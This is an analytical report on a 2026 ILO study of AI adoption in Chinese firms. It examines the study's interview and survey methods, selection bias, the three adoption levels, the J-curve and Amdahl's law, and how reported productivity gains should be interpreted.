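# The ILO Study of AI in Chinese Enterprises: Productivity, Human Roles, Jobs and Skills

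## What the study examined and what it can show

In September 2026 the International Labour Organization (ILO), the United Nations agency for work and employment, published a research brief on how companies in China use artificial intelligence. Governments, employers' associations and trade unions run the ILO together. It is best known for its conventions, which are treaties on working conditions that, unlike the brief, bind the countries that ratify them. In June 2026 it adopted a convention on platform work. *对话国际劳工组织官员* (郭, 2026) describes it as the first to regulate that kind of employment, with protections for ride-hailing drivers and food couriers among others.

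The ILO produced this brief with a team from Renmin University of China, in Beijing. Its first author is Ekkehard Ernst, the ILO's chief macroeconomist. The account below relies on press reports about the brief, not the brief itself. The fullest report is 陈 (2026), *国际劳工组织首席经济学家答一财*, an article and interview with Ernst for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai. The state news agency Xinhua later added a figure on manufacturers.

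### Terms

AI adoption means any use of AI in a firm's work, from one employee's tool to a business built around the technology. Generative AI produces text, images, code or speech on request. An AI agent carries out several steps of a task by itself. Xinhua's *AI agents clock in at Chinese farms, factories, firms* (2026) describes one at a factory in Nanjing owned by the telecommunications company ZTE. At night, the agent reviews the next day's production orders, identifies the materials the lines will need most and has them moved closer before the morning shift. A ZTE vice president said the distance travelled each month to collect materials had dropped from more than 400,000 metres to about 160,000.

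Adoption is a broad term, so the number of adopters depends heavily on who answers and what counts as adopting. The table compares four figures that Xinhua reported in November and December 2026. The first two come from Xinhua's *Chinese enterprises embrace AI to reshape workplace* (2026), the third from the article on agents, and the last from Xinhua's *China has a job for AI* (2026).

| Origin of the figure | Who it covers | What counts as use | Share |
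|---|---|---|---|
| Zhaopin (a recruitment platform), Peking University and others | Professionals | Chat models, agents or internal company systems, at least once a week | 97.5% |
| KPMG | Chinese enterprises | Agents deployed in technology or IT functions | 81% |
| Shaqiu, a Chinese research organisation | Chinese enterprises | Agents | 40.3% |
| Official statistics | Larger manufacturers | AI in "key application scenarios" | More than one third |

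Even the results of the two surveys that asked enterprises about agents differ by a factor of two. Someone who drafts one email a week with a chatbot counts as an adopter in the first row, but their employer may not appear in any other row.

Labour productivity is output per worker or per hour worked. If ten clerks settle 500 claims a day, their productivity is 50 claims each. That figure doubles if they settle 1,000 claims, or if five of them leave and the other five still settle 500. A rise in labour productivity therefore does not show whether the firm produced more or cut staff. The measure also excludes what the firm paid for its software.

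### The sample and the main findings

The study draws on in-depth interviews at 21 Chinese enterprises and questionnaires from 1,591 working people. The sample covers manufacturing, finance, business services and other sectors. The firms range from a start-up of 8 people to an insurance group with 270,000 employees.

Ernst's main conclusion, he told 陈, is that Chinese companies use AI more strategically than companies in most countries, and that a good number have begun to think about changing their business model, which is the deepest of the study's three levels of adoption. The brief describes two firms that show signs of doing so. It also reports that an insurer's customer service staff more than doubled the items they process in a day, and Xinhua reported that some manufacturers said their production efficiency had risen by 20 to 30 percent. However, most of the firms had no systematic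 way to evaluate what AI had done for them. Ernst saw no marked rise in unemployment so far. He was worried about young people starting work, but expected workers whose jobs complement AI to benefit.

Part of this is Ernst's judgment as an economist, which the 21 firms alone cannot confirm. He called the comparison with other countries his impression. He mentioned similar surveys elsewhere, but the interview includes no numbers from them. Interviews at 21 companies and a questionnaire for people who already have work cannot measure national unemployment. The finding about missing evaluation has firmer support because interviewers can ask firms directly about their own practices.

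### What interviews and questionnaires are good for

Interviews are better for learning how a firm made a change. Xinhua's account of a metal-parts factory in Qingdao shows the kind of detail they can bring out. The factory uses AI to write instructions for the machines that make precision moulds. Before the system could work, a team of 80 people spent a year collecting, cleaning and standardising technical drawings, because mould engineers draw differently. When the factory first used the system in July, it produced a component 0.2 millimetres too large because the software had relied on a three-dimensional drawing without checking it against the two-dimensional plan. Engineers then added an automatic check, and other mould makers have since adopted the system.

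Another manufacturer could learn a good deal from that story about what the labour was spent on, what broke first and how the engineers fixed it. The financial benefit is harder to judge. The factory's director said the system saves more than 3 million yuan (about $447,000) a year, or about 37,500 yuan for each of the 80 people who prepared the data. If they worked on it full time, their pay may well have exceeded the first year's saving. An interviewer can ask about this, but the answer will come from someone inside the firm, often someone who chose the system and has a reason to speak well of it.

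The study also cannot show how common any practice is, because it covers only 21 firms. Even if the researchers had drawn them at random from all Chinese companies and found a practice in half of them, the usual 95 percent margin of error would be about 21 percentage points either way, so the true share could lie anywhere between 29 and 71 percent. A few cases can still show that something is possible, which is useful when it is new. For example, two companies have gone some way towards rebuilding their business around AI, which is enough to show that companies can do so.

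For the questionnaire, the margin of error shrinks to about 2.5 percentage points if its 1,591 respondents are treated as a random sample. But that margin covers only chance variation in who was sampled. If the invitations went out through firms already keen on AI, or if people who like the tools were more likely to reply, the estimate would be skewed, and more responses would make it look more precise without correcting it.

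A questionnaire is a sound way to find out whether employees use AI, whether they trust it and whether they feel that it saves them time. Their perceptions can help a firm decide what training to offer, for instance. But an employee who says that AI has made the work a fifth faster is comparing today with a remembered past, and probably has no record of either. Ernst told Chen that most companies find it hard to state their own productivity gain. They can measure single tasks quite exactly, such as calls answered or CVs processed, but most lack rigorous measures for an employee, a team or the whole company. This is a reason for caution about the 20 to 30 percent gains in "production efficiency" that some manufacturers reported. Xinhua did not define the term, and a manufacturer may have meant the speed of one line or the output of the entire plant.

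### What would have happened without AI

A firm that performs better after adopting AI might have improved without it. Interviews and questionnaires cannot rule this out, even if the answers are accurate.

Output per worker in China rose by an average of 6.0 percent a year between 2021 and 2025, according to 杨 (2026), in *深入挖掘人工智能驱动的生产率增长潜力*. At that pace it rises by 19 percent in three years and 26 percent in four. A factory that installed AI and merely matched the national average for four years could truthfully report a gain within the manufacturers' range, even if the AI had contributed nothing. Over six months, the same growth would explain a gain of only about 3 percent. Xinhua did not give the period the manufacturers had in mind, so it is unclear how much of their reported gains ordinary growth could explain.

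A randomized experiment deals with the problem by assigning AI access by chance. An insurer with 200 claims clerks could give the AI tool to 100 chosen by lot and leave the other 100 without it. Both groups would face the same busy season, managers and new claims form, and would include roughly equal numbers of experienced and eager clerks. If after three months the first group settled 15 percent more claims per hour, and the gap was too large to be luck, the insurer could attribute it to the tool. Nothing in the press coverage suggests that the ILO and Renmin researchers ran such a test. For their broadest question it would have been close to impossible, since it would have required, for example, rebuilding a random half of the country's recruitment firms around AI.

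Statistical comparison of many users and non-users falls somewhere in between. Colajanni (2026), in *The effects of AI on Europe's productivity*, a working paper for the business association Eurochambres, found that AI adoption in European countries is associated with higher labour productivity. The paper's fixed-effects regression removes differences that stay constant over time, such as one country having always been richer than another, but not things that change along with adoption. If companies buy AI in the same good years in which they buy new machinery, the estimated effect of AI may include some of the effect of the machinery. Still, this kind of study includes places and periods with little AI, which gives it a point of comparison that interviews with users lack.

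### How choosing successful adopters inflates the picture

The choice of firms can mislead even if every firm tells the truth. Of the organisations KPMG surveyed for its 2026 global technology report, 88 percent were incorporating AI agents into their systems, but only 24 percent reported a return on their investment across several uses, according to Xinhua's article on agents. Some of the others may have earned a return on a single use, but a researcher looking for good examples would find them mostly in that 24 percent.

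Suppose 100 firms adopt AI. If 24 of them raise their output per worker by 25 percent, the middle of the manufacturers' range, and the other 76 gain nothing, the average gain is 6 percent. A researcher who interviews only the successful firms will find an average gain of 25 percent, about four times the average for all 100.

Even much milder selection can distort the results. Suppose the researcher invites all 100 firms, but the successful ones are three times as likely to accept, because managers enjoy describing a success and seldom volunteer to discuss a failed purchase. Almost half of the firms interviewed will then be successes, and the average gain among those interviewed will be about 12 percent, twice the average across all 100 firms. If the invitation asks for companies that use AI, firms that tried it and gave it up may be left out entirely.

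Something similar happens inside each firm. A manager who agrees to talk will probably bring up the department where AI worked best. The researchers then publish the most vivid of the cases they hear about, and journalists pick the most vivid of those.

It is unknown whether Ernst and his colleagues chose firms for their success. The firms ranged from 8 to 270,000 employees, so the findings don't reflect only large companies, but the firms could still all be enthusiastic about AI. The researchers stressed that most firms could not properly evaluate their gains, which makes it less likely that they set out to showcase successes.

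Caixin's *AI省下的时间去了哪里* (2026) described a much larger survey of executives who had not been picked as examples. The Atlanta Federal Reserve, the Bank of England, the German central bank and other institutions surveyed nearly 9,000 executives in seven countries, and 78 percent of their companies already used AI. The executives estimated that over the past three years AI had added about 0.2 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 0.6 percent in all. These estimates are also self-reported, so self-reporting alone cannot explain why they are so far below the Chinese figure of 20 to 30 percent. The survey figure is an average that includes companies where AI had changed little, while the Chinese figure describes "some" manufacturers and perhaps only part of their production.

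### What the press reports leave out

News reports can also repeat a self-reported figure as fact. Xinhua's English article of 10 November said that some Chinese manufacturers "reported" efficiency gains of 20 to 30 percent. Its Korean version three days later, *대기업 3분의 1 이상 도입...中 제조업에 부는 AI 바람* (2026), says the ILO reported that the manufacturers' efficiency rose by that much, and does not mention that the figure came from the manufacturers. It also omits the oversized component from Qingdao. Neither version gives the ILO study's title or mentions Renmin University, so the link to the brief is inferred from the publisher, month and subject.

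陈 described the sample in more detail but did not explain how the researchers chose the 21 enterprises or found the 1,591 respondents. It is unclear whether the respondents work at those enterprises. The article includes no survey questions and no percentages from the answers. All of its figures on results come from individual companies, so the survey, which is the larger part of the study, is almost absent from the coverage. The article also does not name the Renmin researchers.

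The most serious of these gaps is how the researchers chose the firms. If they drew companies from a business register and most agreed to take part, the cases would support some conclusions about Chinese enterprises in general. If a software supplier or a local government recommended companies because they had good results, the figures would show only what AI can do where it has gone well.

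## Three depths of AI adoption: tasks, workflows and business models

Ernst and his colleagues measure how deeply a company has adopted AI on a three-level scale, as 陈 explains. At the task level, employees use AI tools for particular pieces of work. At the workflow level, the company redesigns the order and division of work around AI. At the business-model level, AI changes how the whole company creates value.

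The press coverage gives no test for placing a company on this scale, but it helps to ask what would happen if the company's AI stopped working for a month. If an insurer's clerks use a chatbot to draft letters, they would go back to writing the letters themselves, and claims would take longer. If software checks every claim on arrival, pays the simple ones and sends the rest to specialists, the insurer would have to bring back its old procedure and find people to run it, but its customers would still hold the same policies. If the insurer sells delivery riders accident cover by the hour for a few cents, which is profitable only because software handles the pricing and the claims, it would have to withdraw the product.

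Real cases are harder to classify. At the dairy company Mengniu, an employee with no programming background built an agent that asks farm workers about a sick cow's symptoms and suggests a diagnosis. The company told Xinhua that the time needed to assess a case had fallen from about a day and a half to two hours. The agent changes how farms deal with sick cows but not Mengniu's business of selling milk, so it probably belongs at the workflow level.

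Zhang Qianchao, a 29-year-old in Hangzhou, is harder to classify. He sells custom baseball caps abroad with the help of about 80 AI agents and can generate more than 2,000 designs a month. His shop could hardly run without them, yet selling caps online is an old business. For a new company like his, it also makes sense to ask whether it offers customers a product or a price they couldn't get before.

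### Two companies near the business-model level

Two companies in the brief show signs of moving towards the business-model level. One is a talent-management firm that rebuilt its entire recruitment business on AI. Its junior consultants now complete work that used to require mid-level or senior staff, and some international projects that were not feasible before now are.

The change in who does the work would by itself put the firm only at the workflow level. The international projects are better evidence of a new business model because they give the firm something new to sell. 陈 does not say what had kept the firm from taking on such projects. If it was the cost of senior staff, AI could make the projects profitable. For example, a project that pays 100 loses money if it costs 120 in senior consultants' time, but it becomes worth taking if junior consultants can do it with AI for 70.

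The other company, in education technology, used AI study rooms to cut its operating costs by 80 percent, and it halved its prices. Suppose it used to charge 100 per student and spend 60. It now charges 50 and spends 12, so its profit per student has fallen from 40 to 38. Students receive the whole cost saving and a little more, and the company needs about 5 percent more of them to earn the same profit as before.

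The result depends on the assumed starting cost, which 陈 does not report. If the company used to spend 90 of every 100 it charged, its margin has risen from 10 to 32. It earns more per student than before if its starting cost was above 62.5 per 100 charged, and less if it was below. The operating costs may also leave out what the company spent developing the system.

Half-price tuition may bring in families who could not afford the old price, which would be a good reason to call this a new business model. If the same families pay less for the same service, it looks more like a successful cost cut.

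### Ernst's argument

These cases matter to Ernst because, as he told 陈, the large gains come from changes in business models, if history is a guide. He considers changes to tasks and workflows important but not enough to raise productivity across an economy. He also has the impression that more companies in China are considering changes to their business models, while those in most other countries remain at the task or workflow level. This implies that China may gain more from AI, although 陈 does not quote him as saying so.

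Even if both claims are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone, because a company that considers a new business model may never try it, or may try it and fail. Suppose 30 percent of companies in one country consider it and 10 percent of those succeed, while in another country only 15 percent consider it but 25 percent of those succeed. The second country would have a larger share of transformed companies, 3.75 percent compared with 3 percent.

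### Electrification and the productivity J-curve

Electrification is the best-known historical parallel. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine typically drove all the machines through overhead shafts and belts. Many owners first replaced the engine with an electric motor but kept the shafts and belts, so the machines still had to stand where the shafts could reach them. Larger gains came later, when each machine had its own motor and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* (2026), a paper that proposes a way to score companies' potential for change, cites the economist Paul David's 1990 work on this delay and puts the possible lag for major general-purpose technologies at 20 to 30 years.

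This history supports only part of Ernst's claim. A mill that rearranged its looms still sold cloth, so it had reached the workflow level on the ILO study's scale. Its experience suggests that adding a new technology to an old arrangement achieves little, but it does not show that redesigning the workflow is insufficient. Electricity also created new businesses, such as household appliances, which fit Ernst's claim better. To confirm the claim, historians would have to show that those businesses contributed more to growth than the reorganised factories did.

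The productivity J-curve is one explanation for such delays. Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson proposed it in 2021. Suppose a company has 100 employees who each produce 100 units a day, and it assigns 10 of them to clean up data, retrain colleagues and redesign processes for a year. Output drops by 10 percent while the payroll stays the same, so measured labour productivity drops by 10 percent too. The company has built something valuable, but its accounts show the ten salaries as a running cost rather than an investment. The next year all 100 are back at work, each producing 115 units. On a graph, productivity dips and then climbs above its starting point, roughly like a J. (Anyone who starts measuring at the bottom of the dip will find a gain of 28 percent, when the real improvement is 15.)

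*The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* reports that when the three economists corrected for this kind of unrecorded investment, they found total factor productivity (output relative to all inputs combined) was 15.9 percent higher by 2017 than in official figures.

Some evidence suggests the same pattern with AI. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), a paper about software development, cites US Census Bureau data on early industrial AI, in which most firms had disruptions at first and improvements later. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) describes similar findings for manufacturers, whose productivity recovered as they invested in data, retraining and new processes. The two papers seem to describe the same research, so they should probably count as one piece of evidence.

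In *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms*, Yu, Fleming and colleagues (2026) looked for the curve among large American companies. They collected the passages about AI from annual reports for 2016 to 2025 and had a language model score each company from 1 (no adoption) to 5 (AI embedded throughout the business). US law forbids materially false statements in these reports. In 2025, 11 percent of the companies scored 5. Among technology companies, the average net profit margin was 14.4 percent at score 1, 12.4 percent at score 3 and 17.4 percent at score 5.

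That is a J-curve in profits, but the researchers found no significant link between AI adoption and revenue per employee, their measure of productivity. They also stress that their results do not show causation. More profitable technology companies may simply have more money to spend on AI.

Revenue per employee can understate AI's effect on productivity in companies that pass the savings on to customers. If the education company halved its staff as well as its prices and kept all its students, each employee would serve twice as many students but bring in the same revenue.

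The J-curve is also hard to disprove. In a survey of 205 executives in China by Deloitte China and a University of Hong Kong research centre, 49 percent said returns on AI had fallen short of expectations, according to Yicai Global's *Half of Chinese Firms' Actual Returns on Using AI Are Below Expectations* (2026). Their companies may be at the low point of the J-curve, or they may have wasted their money. A forecast with dates would help distinguish the two. The model in *The AI Transformation Gap Index (AITG)* assumes that most costs come in the first 12 to 18 months and that benefits emerge after 24 to 42 months. On that timetable, companies that reorganised in 2026 should see gains by about 2030. If they don't, someone who expects the 20-to-30-year lag could still argue that it is too early to judge.

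Cai Fang, an economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, expects AI's effect on labour productivity to follow a J-curve. Yicai Global's *AI's Impact on Employment Not Yet Seen in Global Economic Data* (2026) reported his warning that companies may replace workers before productivity improves.

Like the history of electrification, newer survey evidence does not show whether a new business model brings more than a new workflow. The consulting firm BCG sorts companies by whether they deploy AI tools, reshape workflows or invent new business models and products, which is close to the ILO scale. In BCG's *AI at Work* (2026), 67 percent of respondents at companies that were reshaping or inventing saw measurable business improvement, compared with 43 percent at companies that only deployed tools. The gap may mean that going beyond tools is worthwhile, or that better-run companies are more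 likely to do it. Because BCG combined reshaping and inventing, the comparison cannot separate their effects.

### Are Chinese companies further along?

The most detailed Chinese figures come from a survey of enterprises published in December 2026 by 51job, a recruitment and human resources company. *2026企业AI应用调查显示：近95%已引入* (索, 2026) reported how far the companies had gone in adopting AI. 51job did not use the ILO scale, so the last column is only an approximate match.

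| Stage the company had reached | Share of companies | Nearest ILO level |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 5.13% | None |
| A few employees trying it on their own | 40.56% | Task |
| Regular use in some departments | 23.18% | Task |
| AI in some business processes | 13.74% | Workflow |
| AI as an important basic capability | 5.96% | Workflow |
| AI in strategic planning and used across the organisation | 11.43% | Workflow, possibly business model |

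Almost 95 percent of the companies use AI, but about 64 percent are still at the task level. Only the companies in the last row, one in nine, could be changing their business models, and most of them are probably making smaller changes, since a company can include AI in its strategy and still sell the same things.

Large companies tend to have adopted AI more deeply than smaller ones. Only a few employees were trying AI at 47.61 percent of small and medium-sized companies and 24.73 percent of large ones, according to 秦 (2026), in *前程无忧：近九成五企业已引入AI*. AI had reached business processes or gone deeper at 24.17 percent of small and medium-sized companies and 46.78 percent of large ones. These figures imply that large companies made up about 31 percent of the sample, far more than their share of all Chinese companies. If they made up 2 percent instead, the overall share of companies with AI in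 their processes would drop from 31 percent to about 25 percent.

51job attributes the gap between tasks and workflows to who has the authority to make changes. Employees and departments can start using a tool on their own, at little cost. Once AI enters a core process, senior management has to decide how to change budgets, the division of responsibility and the way departments work together. Most companies have not yet made that shift. The World Economic Forum's *Lessons from Chinese business leaders about integrating AI in the workplace* points out that it may be especially hard for small companies, because a business with 20 or 30 employees may have nobody assigned to redesigning its work.

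Other Chinese surveys show how common AI use is but less about its depth. A survey by Zhaopin and Peking University, in which a University of Hong Kong centre also took part, found that 47.8 percent of professionals use AI every day, up 16.3 percentage points from 2025, but daily use can occur at any level on the scale. A related report by Zhaopin and Peking University comes closer to measuring depth. According to Xinhua, it found that 59.7 percent of enterprises had used "digital employees" to some extent, but only 13.4 percent had added them to the formal headcount and set performance targets for them.

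In KPMG's survey for the third quarter of 2026, 69 percent of respondents worldwide reported agents in IT functions, compared with 81 percent in China. KPMG's *Scaling AI value* (2026) describes the first edition of this quarterly survey, which covered 2,110 senior leaders in 20 countries and territories. China's 12-point lead is some support for Ernst, but a company can use agents in its IT department without changing how its other departments work.

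BCG's results for China suggest the opposite. China Daily reported in December 2025 that most Chinese companies had deployed AI tools, but only a small number had begun to redesign workflows or adjust job roles. Only 18 percent of frontline employees in China said their leaders had given them clear guidance on using AI. The article gives no percentage for redesigned workflows in China, but BCG's own summary in *AI at Work* (Walters, Jang and colleagues, 2025) reports that 57 percent of respondents in the Asia-Pacific region said their organisations were transforming workflows. Among businesses at the forefront of AI adoption worldwide, the figure was 70 percent. BCG did the regional survey in July 2025, so these results may be out of date.

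The strongest support for Ernst comes from *普华永道全球人工智能效能研究中国报告* (2026), the China report from a global study by the accounting and consulting firm PwC. Of the Chinese companies surveyed, 62 percent said AI had transformed their business model to a large or very large extent, and 61 percent had redesigned workflows instead of just adding AI tools. The figures for what the report calls "other companies" were 23 and 26 percent.

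That comparison overstates China's lead, because the "other companies" exclude the 20 percent of companies worldwide that gained most from AI. Of those leaders, 59 percent reported a transformed business model. Including them raises the worldwide figure to about 30 percent, still only half the Chinese figure.

A bigger problem is that PwC's *Three-quarters of AI's economic gains being captured by just 20% of companies* (2026) is based on interviews with 1,217 senior executives, mainly at large listed companies. The median Chinese company in the study spent 10 percent of its revenue on AI, five times the figure for the "other companies". A company that spends so much is unlikely to resemble the typical firm in 51job's survey, where a few employees are trying AI on their own. Executives also know more about the company's plans than frontline staff do, and have more reason to describe those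 plans as transformative.

PwC, BCG and KPMG all sell advice on AI, so they benefit when clients believe that competitors are ahead or that their own use of AI is too shallow. This is a reason to look closely at the wording of the questions, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

Ernst's claim also covers the rest of the world, where companies may be even less advanced. Yu and colleagues cite a US Census Bureau survey from late April 2026, which found that 19.8 percent of American businesses had used AI in any function during the previous two weeks. That is far below 51job's 95 percent, but the Census Bureau surveys businesses of every size, and 51job counted a company even if only a few employees were experimenting with AI.

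BCG's 2026 survey is harder to reconcile with Ernst's view that companies outside China stay at the task or workflow level. It covered 11,749 people in markets including the United States, India, Germany and Japan, but not China. Of these, 42 percent said their organisations were building new business models or products with AI, up from 22 percent a year earlier. A new product does not always mean a new business model, so the figure probably overstates how many of these organisations had reached the deepest level. Still, companies outside China seem to be moving in that direction.

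Ernst may well be right about large Chinese companies, but the case for the average Chinese company is much weaker. His comparison requires answers to the same questions about business models from a representative sample of companies in China and elsewhere, and none of the surveys here collected them.

### Digital China and AI Plus

Ernst offered two possible reasons for China's lead. One is larger investment, which fits PwC's spending figures, at least for big companies. The other is "Digital China", the government's long-term strategy for digital infrastructure, data and the use of digital technology across the economy. He said it helps companies coordinate and anticipate future developments, and 陈 writes that the brief supports this.

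Coordination between companies can matter a good deal at the deeper levels of AI adoption. An employee can use a chatbot whatever other companies do, but a port that wants AI to schedule its cranes and trucks needs data from shipping lines and hauliers. They may not want to pay for compatible systems until they know that the port will use them. A published national plan can persuade each side that the others will invest, though if the plan is wrong, they may all make the same bad investment.

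"AI Plus" is a newer policy for bringing AI into particular industries. Since the government formally launched it in 2024, provinces and companies have accelerated work on specialised tools for mining, ports and logistics, according to Xinhua. The policy aims to raise adoption of applications such as AI agents and new smart devices above 90 percent by 2030. Shaqiu's figure for agents alone, 40.3 percent of enterprises in the first half of 2026, was up from 17.3 percent in late 2024, Xinhua reported.

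It is difficult to tell how much of this is due to policy. AI Plus applies nationwide, so there is no similar group of Chinese companies without it. In the same period, Chinese developers released open models and the price of using AI fell, which would have encouraged adoption anyway. Researchers could learn more by comparing provinces that introduced support at different times, if those provinces were otherwise developing in similar ways.

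The 90 percent target also measures how widely companies and people use AI, not how deeply. A local official who needs to raise the adoption rate will find it much easier to get 100 companies to install an agent than to help one company rebuild its business. If Ernst is right that the large gains come from new business models, China could meet its target and still miss most of those gains.

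## What counts as a productivity gain

A company may report a productivity gain when one task goes faster, when each employee gets more done in a day, or when the whole enterprise produces more from the same total inputs. AI often has a large effect on single tasks and a much smaller one on the company as a whole.

Suppose an insurance clerk spends one hour of an eight-hour day writing letters, and a chatbot cuts that to half an hour. At the task level, the clerk's productivity has doubled. At the worker level, it rises by about 7 percent, and only if the clerk spends the spare half hour on useful work. The firm-level gain is smaller if most of the insurer's employees write no letters, and the insurer must also pay for the chatbot. Across the economy, some of the gain may disappear if the insurer wins customers from a rival whose staff then have less to do.

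杨 makes the same point about Chinese companies. A company is a system of connected steps, so faster tasks raise its productivity only after it has adjusted its procedures, staffing and management. Gains at individual companies don't automatically raise overall productivity either. If unproductive companies stay in business and resources can't move freely, the productive ones have little room to grow.

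Speed, quality, cost and output can also move in different directions. Clerks may write letters twice as fast but less clearly, so that customers phone to ask what the letters mean. Software that catches mistakes in claims may be worth buying even if it saves no time. METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI systems, surveyed AI users and asked separately how much faster they work with AI and how much more value they produce. A programmer who uses AI to build ten small tools that few people needed could truthfully report a large gain in speed and a small one in value.

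### The two insurance cases

陈 reports that 300 customer service employees at one insurer in the ILO study went from processing 6,000 items a day to 15,000. Daily output per employee rose by a factor of 2.5, from 20 items to 50. In an eight-hour day, the average time per item would have dropped from 24 minutes to just under 10.

The insurer's 150 percent gain is unusually large. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), AI usually raises productivity by 20 to 60 percent in controlled studies of single tasks, and by 15 to 30 percent in most experiments in real workplaces. The insurer's gain is at least five times what most of those workplace experiments found. The report mentions outliers, and the insurer may be one, but the 150 percent figure may also measure something else.

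For example, software may now answer 9,000 simple questions a day by itself while the 300 employees still handle 6,000. The department would then process 2.5 times as many items per employee, although no employee was working faster. That would still be a gain for the insurer, but it would be weak evidence of how AI helps a person do a job.

The source of the extra 9,000 items also matters. The insurer may have had a backlog, taken over work from another department, or gained customers. Some of the items could also be repeat contacts from people whose problem was not solved the first time. If 10 percent of items used to come back and 30 percent do now, the staff would have gone from solving 5,400 problems a day to 10,500, a gain of 94 percent instead of 150. 陈 does not say how the insurer counts an item or whether it tracks repeats.

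The second case is an insurance group that shortened recruitment from 30 days to 13. This measures how long hiring takes, not output per hour. If a recruiter spends ten hours on each new hire over a month, and later spends the same ten hours over two weeks, their productivity has not changed. The 17 days saved could have come from software that sorts applications overnight, or just from managers who approve offers sooner. AI could also halve the recruiter's hours without shortening recruitment, if the company still has to wait a month for the candidate to leave another job.

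Filling vacancies faster can be valuable in itself. A group that fills 1,000 vacancies a year would have each new employee 17 days earlier, or about 47 extra years of employment in total. It would also pay them for that time, so it gains only the difference between the value of their work and their pay. And if the faster process chose worse candidates, more of them might leave within a year and the recruiters would have to replace them.

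### How a large task gain becomes a small firm gain

How much a faster task raises a company's productivity depends mainly on the share of working time the task takes up. If employees work 100 hours and spend 20 of them on a task that AI makes 2.5 times as fast, that task now takes 8 hours and the same work takes 88. Output per hour rises by about 14 percent (100/88 ≈ 1.14).

In general, if a task takes up a share *s* of all hours and becomes *k* times as fast, output per hour rises by a factor of

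1 / (1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

Engineers call this Amdahl's law, after the computer scientist Gene Amdahl, who used the argument in 1967 to show the limits of speeding up one part of a computer system. The table gives the gain in output per hour for a few cases. A speed of 1.25 is within the typical range for workplace experiments, and 2.5 is the insurer's figure.

| Share of all hours the task takes | 1.25 times as fast | 2.5 times as fast | Takes no time at all |
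|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| 20% | 4% | 14% | 25% |
| 50% | 11% | 43% | 100% |

The last column shows an upper limit that better software cannot raise. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), a paper on AI in hardware design, gives an example close to that limit. If a stage takes a fifth of the total time, making it 20 times as fast speeds up the whole process by 23.5 percent, while the maximum possible is 25 percent.

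A productivity gain can involve a tiny share of a large company's workforce. The biggest firm in the ILO study was an insurance group with 270,000 employees. 陈 does not say whether the 300 customer service employees work there, but if they did, they would make up about 0.1 percent of the workforce. Their 150 percent gain would then raise the group's output per hour by less than 0.1 percent.

The formula can be compared with data from an experiment at the e-commerce company Alibaba. *Generative AI in Action* (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's four-week test of an AI assistant in early 2024. Alibaba randomly chose 2,895 of 5,940 fairly new customer service employees to receive the assistant, which suggested a diagnosis and a solution at the start of a chat. Employees could send the suggestions as they were, edit them or ignore them. Using the assistant cut the time needed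 to identify the customer's problem by 32.3 percent but shortened the whole chat by only 4.2 percent.

Identifying the problem took an average of 36 seconds in a chat of almost eight minutes, or 7.6 percent of the time. Cutting that step alone by 32.3 percent would shorten the chat by about 2.5 percent. This estimate was too low because the formula leaves the time for everything else unchanged, while employees also replied faster near the end of the chat, when the assistant was no longer active.

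Access to the assistant had an even smaller effect than use, because employees used its suggestions in fewer than 30 percent of chats. On average, employees with access finished chats 1.1 percent sooner. Both this figure and the 32.3 percent are accurate for the same four weeks.

### When the formula is too optimistic

The formula also assumes that AI creates no new work. If employees in the 20-hour example spend 4 of the 12 hours they save checking what the software wrote, output per hour rises by 9 percent instead of 14. It assumes that quality stays the same, and that customers want the additional output. (If they don't, the company can still raise output per hour by cutting staff.)

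Another assumption is that an hour saved at any step is useful to the company. Suppose a lawyer has to approve every large claim and the lawyers are already fully booked. If clerks prepare the files twice as fast, the lawyers' queue will only grow, and the insurer won't pay out more of these claims until it hires another lawyer or changes the rule. *Between Spark and Silicon* adds that real work does not run in a single line of steps. How long a project takes depends on the longest chain of steps that each have to wait for the one before, and on whether people are free when their turn comes.

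The assumption that seems to fail most often is that people use saved time for more work. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar 2* describes an experiment with 7,137 office workers at 66 companies, in which active users of Microsoft's AI tools spent about two hours a week less on email. In a 40-hour week, that could raise output by about 5 percent if they spent that time on other work. The researchers found no clear sign that they did, although people worked less outside normal hours. That benefits them but doesn't appear in any measure of output.

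The ILO's own evidence review, *The impact of GenAI on jobs, productivity and work organization* (Merola, Ernst and colleagues, 2026), also supports this. It discusses a representative survey of 5,512 workers in South Korea. Those who used generative AI saved an average of 3.8 percent of their active working time, but people who saved more time reported little more output than the rest. Workers spent much of the saved time on leisure at work. In the 20-hour example, if employees spend half of the 12 saved hours on longer breaks, output per hour at work rises by about 7 percent, half of what the formula gives.

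Managers can lose the gain even when employees want to use it. If 12 people each save 40 minutes a day, their department saves eight hours, the equivalent of one full-time employee. But no single person is free to move to other work, and 40 minutes scattered between meetings is hard to use. In *AI and productivity*, Allas calls the loss of gains between individual tasks and the whole economy a "ladder of leakage" and argues that the main obstacle is reallocation. Many companies find it hard to shift resources. In one survey that Allas cites, a third of companies said they moved just 1 percent of their capital a year.

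### Companies that cannot state their gain

Most of the companies in the ILO study had no systematic way to evaluate AI. Ernst told 陈 that this was one of the results that struck the researchers, and that they had found the same in similar surveys in other countries.

Ernst said that some companies hesitate to adopt AI quickly because they can't tell what their spending on it has achieved. In his view, an investor or chief financial officer who has spent millions or even billions on AI tools without knowing the result has little reason to spend more.

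The 51job survey of Chinese companies supports the first half of this account better than the second. 秦 reports that 29.8 percent of companies said they were still exploring AI and could not yet judge its effect. Yet 54.3 percent planned to spend more on it in the coming year, and only 1.16 percent planned to spend less. The 27.82 percent that had not decided may largely be the companies that could not judge the effect, which would fit Ernst's explanation, but the published figures do not link the two answers.

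Poor measurement can also lead companies to spend too much. A company that doesn't know its return may keep paying for an ineffective tool because competitors have it or because the manager who bought it praises it. Ernst's argument covers only companies that respond to uncertainty by holding back spending.

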